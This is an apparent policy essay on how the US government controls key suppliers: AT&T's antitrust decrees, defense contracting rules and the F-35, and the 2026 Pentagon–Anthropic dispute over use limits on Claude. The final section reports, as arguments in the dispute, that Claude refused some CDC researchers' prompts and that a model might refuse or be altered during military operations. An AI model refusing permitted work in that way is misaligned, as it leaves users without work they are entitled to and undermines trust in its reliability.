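The increase in citations began a year before the decree, which seems to weaken the case that the decree caused it. Watzinger and colleagues explain the early start by noting that AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing in the spring of 1954. This is plausible for companies already in touch with AT&T, though the press first mentioned the negotiations only in May 1955. Stronger evidence for the decree's effect is that the economists found no increase in citations from four companies that already shared patents with AT&T. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse had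 patent-sharing agreements with it and were excluded from the free licences, while the telephone company ITT had a patent pool with it. If citations had risen simply because Bell's patents were in promising fields, these companies should have cited them more often too.

Newcomers gained most from the decree. Citations from small, young companies and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, compared with about 6 percent for everyone else. Before the decree, AT&T had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of sales, with lower rates for companies that could offer patents in exchange, but start-ups had few patents to offer.

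Almost all the extra citations came from outside telecommunications. About 58 percent of the freed patents were mainly useful in other industries, where AT&T sold nothing. A maker of measuring instruments, for example, could use a Bell patent and sell the result to any factory. Free patents were of little use to telephone makers because their largest potential customers, AT&T's operating companies, bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made.

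The economists considered another explanation, that telecommunications had run out of good ideas. They found no sign of this, since AT&T's own filing of telecommunications patents did not slow. Their conclusion also assumes that free licences would have had similar effects in every industry if the markets had been equally open, which is harder to check.

Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them. The estimate that the new patents were worth $5.7 billion in today's money is an upper limit, because it assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree. The main pattern is more reliable, and *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the study, again reports a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

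### The break-up of 1984

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, after competitors kept complaining that AT&T's local companies would not connect their equipment or long-distance services. Public criticism of the 1956 settlement had also embarrassed the department, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

AT&T's management believed that its hold on long-distance service allowed it to keep local rates low, and that local bills would have to rise if competition forced long-distance prices down. AT&T could therefore use its regulator-approved prices to argue that competition would harm the public. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1981, concluded instead that regulation itself gave the company reasons to monopolise neighbouring markets. The Pentagon again pressed the department to settle, but Baxter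 refused.

In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local companies. The change took legal effect through the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), which amended the 1956 decree. The 22 companies held two-thirds of AT&T's assets, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Overhaul of AT&T begins as judge dismisses suit*. On 1 January 1984 they became seven independent regional groups, which had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept Long Lines, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

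The break-up opened the telephone equipment market to competition, which the free patents had not done. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, cite figures showing that Western Electric's share of the former Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

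Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patenting in technologies where the Bell System had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. After the break-up, American inventors filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields (margin of error 7 to 31 percent). AT&T and the other successor companies filed about 24 percent fewer than expected, but the economists found no drop in the number of these companies' most important patents.

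### Secure money or forced sharing?

Admirers of Bell Labs usually credit its secure funding for its inventions. The monopoly could spend money on physics that might take twenty years to pay off, and it was large enough to find a use for many unexpected results. The 1956 decree's patent sharing spread inventions that already existed, and it can't explain the transistor, which Bell Labs invented before the 1949 antitrust suit.

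Secure funding can't be the whole explanation, however, because electric utilities worked under the same kind of regulation and had nothing comparable to Bell Labs. AT&T's management chose to build a great laboratory, and regulators allowed the company to charge subscribers for the work. Funding also didn't ensure that the public could use the results. Bell Labs had a working telephone answering machine in the 1930s, but AT&T kept it off the market, and after the war it fought the companies that tried to sell their own.

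The evidence for forced sharing is better measured but narrower. It shows that outsiders used Bell's inventions more when AT&T had to license them for free. AT&T was under pressure to share even before the decree. In 1952, with the antitrust suit pending, it taught dozens of companies to make transistors after each had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, called the suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

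The two explanations are therefore compatible. Subscribers' money and AT&T's choices produced the inventions, and government pressure spread them to companies that AT&T had no reason to help. The decree did little damage to the research because it made only existing patents free and because AT&T, as a regulated monopoly, could still recover its research costs through telephone bills. AT&T kept patenting at close to the expected rate and put more of its effort into telecommunications. A company that depends on sales of its inventions might have cut its research instead.

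The evidence from the 1984 break-up is harder to interpret, because the study of it follows patents only to 1990. AT&T gave up most of Bell Labs in 1996, when it spun off its equipment business as Lucent, and the laboratory later shrank. Patent counts also miss much of the basic science the lab was famous for. The break-up was clearly good for telephone equipment, but it is unclear whether it was good for fundamental physics.

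### Control from a distance

The government had more power over AT&T's prices than over DuPont's or Aerospace's, but almost none over its research. It could limit what AT&T charged for a call, make the company license its patents, bar it from a business and eventually break it up, but it could not tell Bell Labs to study solar cells. The public got the transistor because AT&T wanted something better than vacuum tubes and mechanical switches. When research mattered to the nation but not to a telephone company, the government had to contract for it, as it did for missile work and the running of Sandia.

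Regulators also depended on AT&T for most of what they knew. In 1955 the Justice Department asked the FCC for advice on the antitrust case, and a staff lawyer, Bernard Strassburg, drafted a reply. In one paragraph he acknowledged that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as a competitive market would have made them. In another he wrote that the FCC's powers were only as good as its resources. The commissioners deleted both paragraphs before sending the letter. AT&T, by contrast, had departments that helped its local companies prepare their cases for higher rates. Regulating AI companies as utilities would require a commission that could check the cost of training a model without relying on the company's own accounts.

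The courts had more power over AT&T than the regulators did, but they were slow. In 1949 the Justice Department first asked a judge to separate the telephone companies from their equipment maker, and it took 35 years for that to happen. For much of that time the Pentagon, which needed AT&T for national defense, argued against the separation.

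## How does the government control its main defense contractors?

AT&T could have given up its military work and lived on its telephone business, but most of the large defense contractors have no comparable civilian income. The US government accounted for 73 percent of Lockheed Martin's $71 billion in sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report, and most of the rest came from foreign governments, which need American approval to buy its weapons. The US government's share was more than 85 percent at Northrop Grumman and about 70 percent at General Dynamics, according to their reports for the same year. Boeing, which also sells airliners, earned about 40 percent of its revenue under US government contracts. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* puts RTX, which owns Raytheon and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, at 55 percent, though Dubach's figures seem to include sales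 to foreign governments.

The Pentagon and its main contractors depend on each other. The F-35 fighter brings in about a quarter of Lockheed Martin's revenue, so the company could hardly survive in its present form if the Pentagon stopped buying the plane. The Pentagon plans to buy about 1,700 more F-35s by the mid-2040s, and no other company makes them. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. Competition cannot set the price in such a market, so the government relies on rules about costs, audits and penalties.

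### The F-35 from requirement to upkeep

In the 1990s the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps agreed to replace several older aircraft with three versions of one design. Boeing and Lockheed Martin built competing demonstrators, and in October 2001 the Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin, giving it a cost-plus development contract initially worth about $19 billion. From then on the government had only one possible maker for the aircraft.

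The government buys aircraft in batches and negotiates a price for each batch. Many of these contracts are fixed-price-incentive contracts, under which the two sides agree on a target cost and share any saving or overrun up to a ceiling. If the target is $80 million and the aircraft costs $84 million, an even split means each side pays $2 million of the overrun. The company pays any cost above the ceiling.

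The Pentagon has switched between fixed-price and cost-plus contracts several times. According to *The Myths of the Last Supper* (Mullins, 2025), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara promoted fixed prices in the 1960s to stop cost overruns, but companies bid too low and the overruns continued. The Nixon administration went back to cost-plus contracts, and the Reagan administration then returned to fixed prices. In 1988 Congress banned fixed-price contracts above $10 million unless the work was low-risk. Most major weapon programmes now use some kind of fixed-price contract again.

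Government inspectors check and accept each finished aircraft, but acceptance does not always mean that it is ready for war. The GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that, according to Air Force officials, the programme had taken delivery of jets that could not yet fly missions because their software was late.

Upkeep of the F-35 costs far more than its development did. The GAO estimates that operating and supporting the American fleet until 2088 will cost $1.6 trillion. Lockheed Martin manages most of the support for the airframe and Pratt & Whitney for the engine, so both companies earn money from keeping the aircraft flying as well as from selling it.

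### Checking what a weapon should cost

When a company negotiates a large contract without competition, the Truthful Cost or Pricing Data statute requires it to give the government the facts behind its price and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. Suppose a contractor tells the Pentagon that a supplier charges $4 million for castings, although it already has a newer quote of $3 million. With a 10 percent profit added, the contract price is $1.1 million too high, and the government can recover that sum with interest. The requirement does not apply when several companies compete or when the product is commercial, because lawmakers assumed that the market would keep those prices reasonable.

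The cost accounting standards govern how a company divides its expenses between contracts. For example, a factory might have $10 million of overhead and do equal amounts of work under a fixed-price contract and a cost-plus contract. If the company charges $8 million of the overhead to the cost-plus contract instead of $5 million, the government repays $3 million too much and the company's profit on the fixed-price contract rises by the same amount. The standards require a company to disclose its accounting method and apply it consistently, which makes such shifting harder to hide.

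The Defense Contract Audit Agency examines contractors' books, and the Defense Contract Management Agency keeps staff at the larger plants to monitor the work. Contractors must also maintain six kinds of business system that meet Pentagon standards, including those for accounting, purchasing and tracking government property. If a system has serious faults, the Pentagon can withhold part of what it owes the contractor until the contractor fixes them.

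### Stopping the work and punishing the contractor

Almost every federal contract lets the government terminate it for convenience, meaning for any reason that serves the government's interest. The company recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest, terms that few private customers could get. If an agency ends a $100 million contract after $30 million of work, it pays for that work and the cost of winding down the contract, and the company loses its expected profit on the other $70 million.

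Termination for default is harsher, because the government is declaring that the company broke the contract. It also makes a lawsuit more likely. The Pentagon cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft for default in January 1991, and its dispute with the two manufacturers lasted until a settlement in 2014.

An agency can also bar a company from new federal contracts across the government. A suspension lasts during an investigation, while a debarment usually lasts up to three years. Officials are supposed to use both to protect the government from unreliable suppliers, not to punish past conduct. An agency head can make an exception when there is a compelling reason to buy from the company.

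The False Claims Act of 1863 punishes companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. They owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. In the castings example, a contractor that deliberately hid the cheaper quote could owe $3.3 million before penalties. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, commonly 15 to 30 percent. This gives employees, who often know more than the auditors, a strong reason to report fraud.

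### Looser rules since December 2025

The defense authorization act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025 exempted many contracts from the cost rules. The table combines figures from Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026), the same site's *FY26 NDAA Aims to Raise the Dollar Thresholds* (2025) and the law firm Taft's summary, *FY26 NDAA*.

| Rule | Old threshold | New threshold |
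|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | $2.5 million | $10 million, for contracts signed after 30 June 2026 |
| Cost accounting standards, for a single contract | $2.5 million | $35 million |
| Full coverage by the cost accounting standards | $50 million | $100 million |
| Approval limit for awards without competition | $10 million | $100 million |

These changes affect subcontractors more than the main F-35 contracts, which run to billions of dollars. Under a new prime contract, the supplier of a $9 million part no longer has to certify its cost data, so the government sees less of the costs that make up the total price. Contracting officers must still determine that each price is fair and reasonable, and they can ask for other evidence.

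Section 1826 of the act goes further by exempting nontraditional defense contractors' products and services from the requirement to provide certified cost data, the rules on which costs the government will repay, and the business system requirements. Forvis Mazars' *2026 NDAA* (2026) explains that a company generally qualifies if it has not performed a contract subject to the full cost accounting standards in the past year. The accounting firm cites a George Mason University estimate that more than 90 percent of the defense industrial base qualifies. Lockheed Martin and its peers do not, because they hold many contracts fully covered by those standards.

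The exemptions took effect immediately, without regulations or a dollar limit. Five months later, most contracting officers still did not know about them, according to *A Field Guide to NDC Status* (2026) by the law firm McCarter & English. Dan Ramish told Federal News Network in *A sweeping NDAA change could strip away decades of cost rules* (2025) that he expected the Pentagon to write much simpler replacement rules.

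This could be the most important change for AI companies. A nontraditional contractor such as OpenAI once needed an other transaction agreement to avoid most of the cost rules, but it can now avoid many of them under an ordinary defense contract too.

The rewrite of the federal purchasing rulebook since April 2025 has changed less here. The duty to certify cost data and the False Claims Act are both laws passed by Congress, which a new rulebook cannot repeal. The rulebook can even lag behind the law, as in July 2026, when it still listed the old $2.5 million threshold for certifying cost data although officers already had to apply the new one.

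### Rights to the drawings

The military's rights in a contractor's technical data usually depend on who paid to develop the item, as the GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) explains.

| Who paid for development | The government's usual rights in technical data |
|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights: it may use the data as it likes and give them to anyone |
| The government and the company | Government purpose rights: it may share the data with other companies for government work but not for their commercial use |
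| The company alone | Limited rights: it may use the data itself but generally may not give them to another manufacturer |
| Either or both, by special agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate, though no less than limited rights |

The government also gets unlimited rights in the data it needs to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train people on it, except for detailed manufacturing data, regardless of who paid to develop the equipment. Instructions for removing a corroded panel count as maintenance data, while the exact process for making a new panel is manufacturing data. Some repairs require both, and the law doesn't say which rule then applies. The GAO has asked Congress to resolve this.

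The government also can't use its rights to a drawing if it never ordered the drawing, so contracts must list the data that the company has to deliver, and the government must check what arrives. On the Navy's F/A-18 fighter program, two employees sampled 5 percent of the documents in each delivery and returned the whole delivery if they found an error. They rejected about 80 percent of deliveries because the company had put improper restrictions on the documents.

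When the military lacks the technical data for its equipment, it depends on the original manufacturer, which is the vendor lock the Pentagon wants to avoid with AI. When the crane on a Navy combat ship needed a new hydraulic motor, the repair company would not do the job without the original manufacturer present, and the crew waited two and a half weeks. F/A-18 mechanics tried for more than a decade to get the rights to a set of radio cables, and took cables from grounded aircraft in the meantime. The Army never obtained full rights to its Stryker armoured vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the manufacturer a five-year support contract worth about $534 million without competition.

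The Army did better with a new gun system for the Stryker. It gave bidders credit for offering more data rights, so a company that offered fewer risked losing the order to a rival. The Army obtained a complete set of drawings. Pentagon officials told the GAO that a programme has the most power to obtain data at this early stage.

### An aircraft the military cannot fully repair

The Pentagon missed most of that early opportunity with the F-35. At the time, it often preferred to have manufacturers maintain the weapons they made, and it did not secure much of the technical data that military mechanics would need to do the work themselves. In 2014 the GAO recommended a long-term plan to establish which F-35 data the government owned, which data it still needed and how much that data would cost. The Pentagon agreed, and released an intellectual property strategy in July 2025.

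Mechanics therefore still need contractors for serious corrosion repairs, and there are too few contractors. Official data deliveries are often out of date when they arrive, so the programme pays for access to the company's computer systems to see the current version. Several projects to let mechanics do more of the work never started because the data cost too much or the negotiations took too long.

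The government also has no complete record of how many spare parts it has bought or where they are, even though it owns the parts that are not installed in an aircraft. Contractor employees could transfer government-owned material under procedures the contractor had written.

Between fiscal 2021 and 2025, the share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 to 44 percent. The share of time they could fly all their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent. Missing data can explain only part of this decline. The programme office also blames corrosion, too few spare parts, and years in which the services bought aircraft before they had built enough repair capacity. It now wants about $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal 2031, which it hopes will make the aircraft ready for at least one mission 80 percent of the time by 2030.

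The incentive fees show more directly how weak the government's bargaining position is. From 2020 to 2023, Lockheed Martin could earn about $269 million for improving readiness and the supply of parts. It received more than $114 million, even though readiness and supply mostly stagnated or got worse. The company could earn part of the fee at readiness levels well below what the military services required.

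Lockheed Martin could also have its results adjusted for problems outside its control, such as a delay caused by the military. The adjustments moved it into a higher fee bracket for full readiness in 19 of 39 performance periods, raising this part of its fees from an estimated $30 million to more than $55 million. The GAO found that the adjustments appeared to follow the contract, so the fault lay mainly in the terms the government had accepted. Programme officials told the GAO that the government accepted those terms partly because "the contractor has a lot of leverage in negotiations".

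They also had a fair argument for paying by a narrower measure, since a company that delivers a part on time should not lose its fee because a military depot takes months to install it. The current contract, which runs from 2025 to 2028, therefore rewards Lockheed Martin for supplying parts. The programme's goal is that parts shortages keep no more than 15 percent of the aircraft from flying all their missions, but the company earns some of its fee even at 38 percent and can reach the top fee bracket at 24 percent.

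In 2023 the GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide whether the government or the contractor should lead each part of F-35 upkeep, and what data the government would have to buy if it took over. By March 2026 the department had set up teams to manage the transfer, but it now has to buy those data from a company with no competitor.

### From 51 companies to five

The government once had more major defense contractors to choose from. By a common count, mergers reduced their number from 51 at the start of the 1990s to five. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas for $13.3 billion in 1997.

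Many accounts trace this consolidation to a Pentagon dinner in 1993. Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry showed 20 to 25 industry leaders a chart of how many companies the shrinking budget could support, and urged them to merge. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta and attended, named the dinner the Last Supper. The Pentagon offered to reimburse some restructuring costs, a policy critics called "payoffs for layoffs".

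Mullins, a former Pentagon adviser now at Vanderbilt University, argues that the mergers would have happened anyway. By one estimate, the number of companies supplying key defense sectors fell from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987, even though military spending was high. At the same time, foreign competition was driving American manufacturers out of civilian markets. The military's share of American aircraft output rose from 43 percent in 1977 to 66 percent in 1985, which left manufacturers very vulnerable when the Cold War ended. In 1992, Perry's predecessors were already telling executives to expect mergers.

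She also cites statistical work that found defense mergers were more closely related to mergers in the wider economy than to military spending. This is good evidence that the dinner did not start the consolidation, but weaker evidence of how far it would have gone without official encouragement. Mullins accepts that the Pentagon may have sped up the consolidation and helped some mergers escape antitrust challenges they deserved. The government could stop a merger when it wanted to. In 1998 the Justice Department sued to prevent Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

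Mullins traces the problem to the 1950s, when the government became the permanent sole customer for weapons that few companies could afford to develop. She therefore thinks the government needs to manage the industry deliberately, with enough skilled staff of its own to do so. If one dinner had caused the problem, a friendlier attitude to new companies might solve it.

### When the government's specification kills

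In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court created the government contractor defense. A Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that his son could not get out because the escape hatch opened outward. The military's contract had required such a hatch, so the company could not have met both the contract and the safety duty that the father relied on.

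A manufacturer has this defense against a claim over a defective design if it can show that:

1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment matched them;
3. the manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The last condition keeps a company from protecting itself by hiding what it knows. The Court reasoned that the government is immune from lawsuits over such design choices, and that a manufacturer held liable for them would raise its prices to cover the cost. Shielding the manufacturer may make sense for the budget, but it can leave an injured service member with nobody to sue, because another rule generally bars service members from suing the government over injuries in service.

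The Supreme Court clarified the limits of this defense in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, a Taliban operative working for a Fluor subcontractor at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there with tools he had checked out at work. He killed five people and injured 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had confronted him. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit against Fluor because it arose from combat activities. The Supreme Court revived it 6–3 because *Boyle* protects a contractor only for doing what the government told it to do.

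The majority also repeated that the defense generally does not cover a stock product, or a defect that the government's specifications did not address. A general AI model that the Pentagon buys in its commercial form closely resembles a stock product. A model trained to military requirements might qualify, but only if the requirements were precise about the behaviour that caused the harm. Writing such precise requirements is harder for a language model than for a hatch.

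### What a weapons maker can refuse

A defense company can decline to bid on a weapon it finds objectionable. But once the government has accepted an F-35, Lockheed Martin has no say in which lawful missions it flies. The company is responsible for the price and for meeting the specification, while the military decides how to use the aircraft and is responsible for that use. The military's dependence on the company for repairs could give Lockheed Martin some practical influence over how many aircraft fly, but that influence has led to disputes about money and data rather than missions.

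The government's power over price and conduct depends on having someone else to buy from. In 2003 the Air Force found that Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing to launch military satellites. It suspended Boeing's rocket units for about 20 months and took seven launches from the company. The Air Force could impose these penalties because Lockheed Martin also had a suitable rocket and could take over the launches.

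By contrast, the Pentagon kept buying from Raytheon after the company agreed in 2024 to pay more than $950 million to settle investigations into inflated prices and foreign bribery, and accepted an outside monitor. Raytheon makes the Patriot air defense system, so barring it would have hurt the Army as well as the company. This does not prove that the Pentagon spared Raytheon for lack of an alternative, because companies that cooperate and reform often escape debarment.

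In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin combined their government rocket businesses in a joint venture, with the Pentagon's support. Until it certified SpaceX in 2015, the Air Force had no other company it could move its most important launches to.

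## Who decides what the government may do with an AI company's model?

Lockheed Martin cannot tell the Air Force which missions to fly with an F-35, but AI companies often write use restrictions into their contracts. Until 2026, the Pentagon accepted some from Anthropic. The Pentagon then demanded permission for "any lawful use" of the company's models. Anthropic refused to drop two of its restrictions, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. Two courts have ruled on that attempt and reached opposite results.

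### From accepted limits to an ultimatum

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that it obtained through Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on undisputed facts.

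Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its commercial policy. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human control. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions. The Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a security problem at the time. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the prototype agreement of July 2025.

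The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

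Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Their correspondence stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In public the two sides were blunter. Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses by democracies in a January essay, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

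On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later wrote that these threats contradicted each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as essential. The military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the threats aren't strictly incompatible, but together they look more like bargaining than the result of a security assessment.

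Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google, which supply both the Pentagon and Anthropic, to choose between those two customers.

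Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei another draft of the contract and wrote that "we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic went to court on 9 March.

### How a lawful-use clause differs from a fixed limit

A fixed limit forbids a use until both parties change the contract. A lawful-use clause instead lets the government use the model in any way that Congress, the courts and the executive branch allow at the time, so the permitted uses can expand without the company's consent.

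The difference matters most where the law is old or leaves much to the government's discretion. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records for ten million phones. Its analysts might have time to examine a few hundred people, whereas an AI model could combine the records with other data and write a profile of everyone. Each purchase and search might be legal, although nobody who wrote the law expected an agency to profile a whole population. For weapons, the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite its directives.

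The Pentagon sees this flexibility as the clause's advantage. Congress can ban a kind of surveillance for every agency and supplier, and voters can hold members responsible for the decision, whereas a contract with one company binds only the users of that company's model.

### The Pentagon's case

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues on constitutional grounds that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public, rather than with Anthropic's unelected executives. The military also buys from several AI companies, and if each wrote its own exceptions, a commander would have to know which operations each company's model could be used for.

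Someone has to decide where even a narrow exception begins. An intelligence agency searching for a foreign agent's contacts will collect some information about Americans, and the contract would have to say when that becomes mass surveillance. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exemption from one of the limits. He took this to mean that the company was claiming a role in approving operations. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reported that the Pentagon denied wanting to carry out mass surveillance or use weapons without human involvement. In the Pentagon's view, the exceptions gave a private company a say over the military and prevented nothing that the military intended to do.

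The practical argument is that the model could fail during a mission. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during fighting. The government also pointed to an incident in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some of the researchers' prompts. A refusal that wastes a few hours in a laboratory could get people killed during an attack.

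Testing might not reveal the problem beforehand. The Justice Department argued that the models are too opaque to evaluate, according to Huamani (2026). Two of the three appeals judges seemed to share this worry at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas calling the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box". A department that cannot fully inspect a product has to rely more on its maker, and by March the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

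### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument about weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not questioning the military's operational expertise. The company that trains a model has usually seen more of its failures than any customer. A weapons maker is expected to warn the buyer if it knows its equipment is dangerous in some use, and Anthropic went further by refusing to sell for that use.

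The argument about surveillance relied more on civil liberties. Anthropic held that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A promise to obey the law does little to prevent surveillance that the law does not cover. Congress could pass new laws, but that might take years, and Anthropic would be supplying Claude in the meantime.

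Anthropic also denied that it had a veto in any practical sense. It had never objected to a particular military operation, according to Amodei, and it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The CDC researchers had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. If the Pentagon disliked the terms, it could buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to make the switch easy.

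This offer is central to the company's claim of retaliation. A customer that only wants different terms can let the contract end. The government instead denounced Anthropic on social media, barred it from all federal agencies and told thousands of contractors to stop dealing with it. The company estimated that these measures could cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

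Both sides' arguments have gaps. The Pentagon could have accepted limits on things it said it did not want to do, with a clause on who settles doubtful cases. Anthropic had no public mandate, yet it was asking an elected government to defer to its judgement and give up uses that Congress had not forbidden. Anthropic's evidence on reliability supports a limit that lasts until the models improve, but its concern about surveillance would remain even if Claude worked perfectly.

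### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged the designation made under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law, in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

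The courts disagreed from the start. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her while the case continued. On 8 April, when the United States was fighting Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of military AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

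On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into it or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract, and the government had no specific reason to think the company would turn to sabotage. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found difficult.

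The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. In his first declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later, he discussed only the danger that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it.

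She also found procedural failures. The law requires the Secretary to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters to the committees did not discuss them. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company.

On free speech, Lin concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if the company had kept quiet, and she held that it had not. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric in their posts, and Michael had cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with the company. But Lin rejected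 Anthropic's separate argument that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court found that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It did not dispute Lin's view that § 3252 requires one, or that Anthropic had none. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

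| Issue | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Risk from the model | No specific reason to expect sabotage; the Pentagon tests each version | Reasonable to fear a refusal during operations |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
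| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the urgency |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Much of the disagreement over intent comes from one phrase. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic read "manipulate" as another form of malicious conduct, like the acts before it. The majority read it more broadly and found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The wording gives some support to the majority's reading, because "maliciously" modifies only one item in the list, and some to Anthropic's, because sabotage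 is also intentional.

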